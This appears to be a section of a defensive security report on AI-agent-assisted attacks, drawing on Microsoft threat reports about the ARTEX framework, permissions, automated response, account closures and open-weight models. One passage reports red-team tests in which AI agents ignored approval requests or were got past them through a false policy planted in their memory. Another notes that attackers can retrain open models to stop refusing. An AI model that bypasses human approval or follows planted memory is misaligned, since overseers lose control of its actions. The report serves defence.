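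Password attacks fell 26% in a year, a trend that fits Microsoft's advice. The company calls the drop strong evidence that multifactor authentication and passkeys are forcing attackers to change their methods. The share of adversary-in-the-middle phishing and token theft more than doubled in the first half of 2026, though it remained comparatively small. Better phishing kits could also have drawn attackers away from guessing passwords, so stronger logins may not explain the whole decline.

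### Measures that don't wait for a person

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused this agent framework, including two from North Korea and the Chinese group Salt Typhoon. They use it to speed up work they were already doing, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords. A defense that makes one of these steps impossible therefore still works, however fast the agent is.

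Narrow permissions are the best example. If the wholesaler's website uses a cloud account only to store photographs, the account doesn't need permission to delete databases. If the account lacks that permission, the cloud service will refuse every deletion an agent attempts with stolen login details, however fast it tries. Narrow permissions would have limited the damage in the Azure attack, but they help less with software like ConnectWise's backup product, which has to read nearly everything.

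ARTEX's users were searching GitHub for secrets, which defenders can keep out of the code they publish. Published secrets need to be replaced, because deleting them from the page doesn't remove the copies.

Restricting outbound traffic has a more mixed record. It may have delayed the attackers at the internet provider, but only for minutes, because one server could still connect to the outside.

Measures that depend on a person's reaction are less effective. Agarwal and Jamodkar report notifying customers less than 30 minutes after the first detection. That is quick when a fraudulent hire plans to stay for months, but the attackers at the internet provider were reading subscriber records after seven minutes.

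The alternative is to let software respond automatically. Microsoft's November digest describes systems that isolate a computer, disable an account or end its sessions once the combined evidence passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also locks out more honest employees. Attackers may also gain access to the controls. In one case, they used a privileged cloud account to close security alerts and mark others as less serious.

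Human approval is not a guaranteed safeguard for a company's own AI agents either. Microsoft reports that in its red team's tests, requests for approval were ignored, or were bypassed through a false policy planted in the agent's memory.

People are more useful before an attack, when they have time to close off routes. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) promotes a product that uses a published threat report to check a company's exposure and rank the fixes it needs. The general advice is to do this work promptly, with or without the product. Nobody has published a comparison of companies that did and didn't take these steps, so the case for them rests on how the known attacks worked.

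### Closing accounts and seizing services

AI providers can act before an attack reaches anyone. They can monitor how customers use their models, close accounts and warn other companies, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2024. They need to monitor whole accounts, because many of the attackers' individual requests look ordinary. Closing accounts hinders attackers only modestly. Forest Blizzard lost its OpenAI accounts and later used a different company's model.

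Seizing a criminal service can achieve more because many criminals depend on it. After Microsoft and its partners seized Tycoon2FA's domains in March 2026, the operators moved to new hosting companies, and Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports a "partial recovery". By June, Tycoon2FA's activity was 95% below its peak. Microsoft measures that fall from November 2025, so some of it may have come before the seizure. Tycoon2FA's share of phishing that hides behind a CAPTCHA also fell, from 76% in December to 12% in June. Some of its customers may have moved to competitors.

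None of this applies to an open-weight model running on the attackers' own computer, because no provider sees the prompts. Attackers can also retrain such a model to stop refusing requests. They may still rent computing power, and they need servers and web addresses, so the companies that supply these have some influence, but those companies don't see what the model produces.

For now, the main limit on attackers is that open models are less capable. Microsoft says the first complete autonomous attacks in laboratories took place between April and June 2026. If open models remain seven months behind, as Microsoft estimates, attackers will be able to download a similarly capable model between November 2026 and January 2027.
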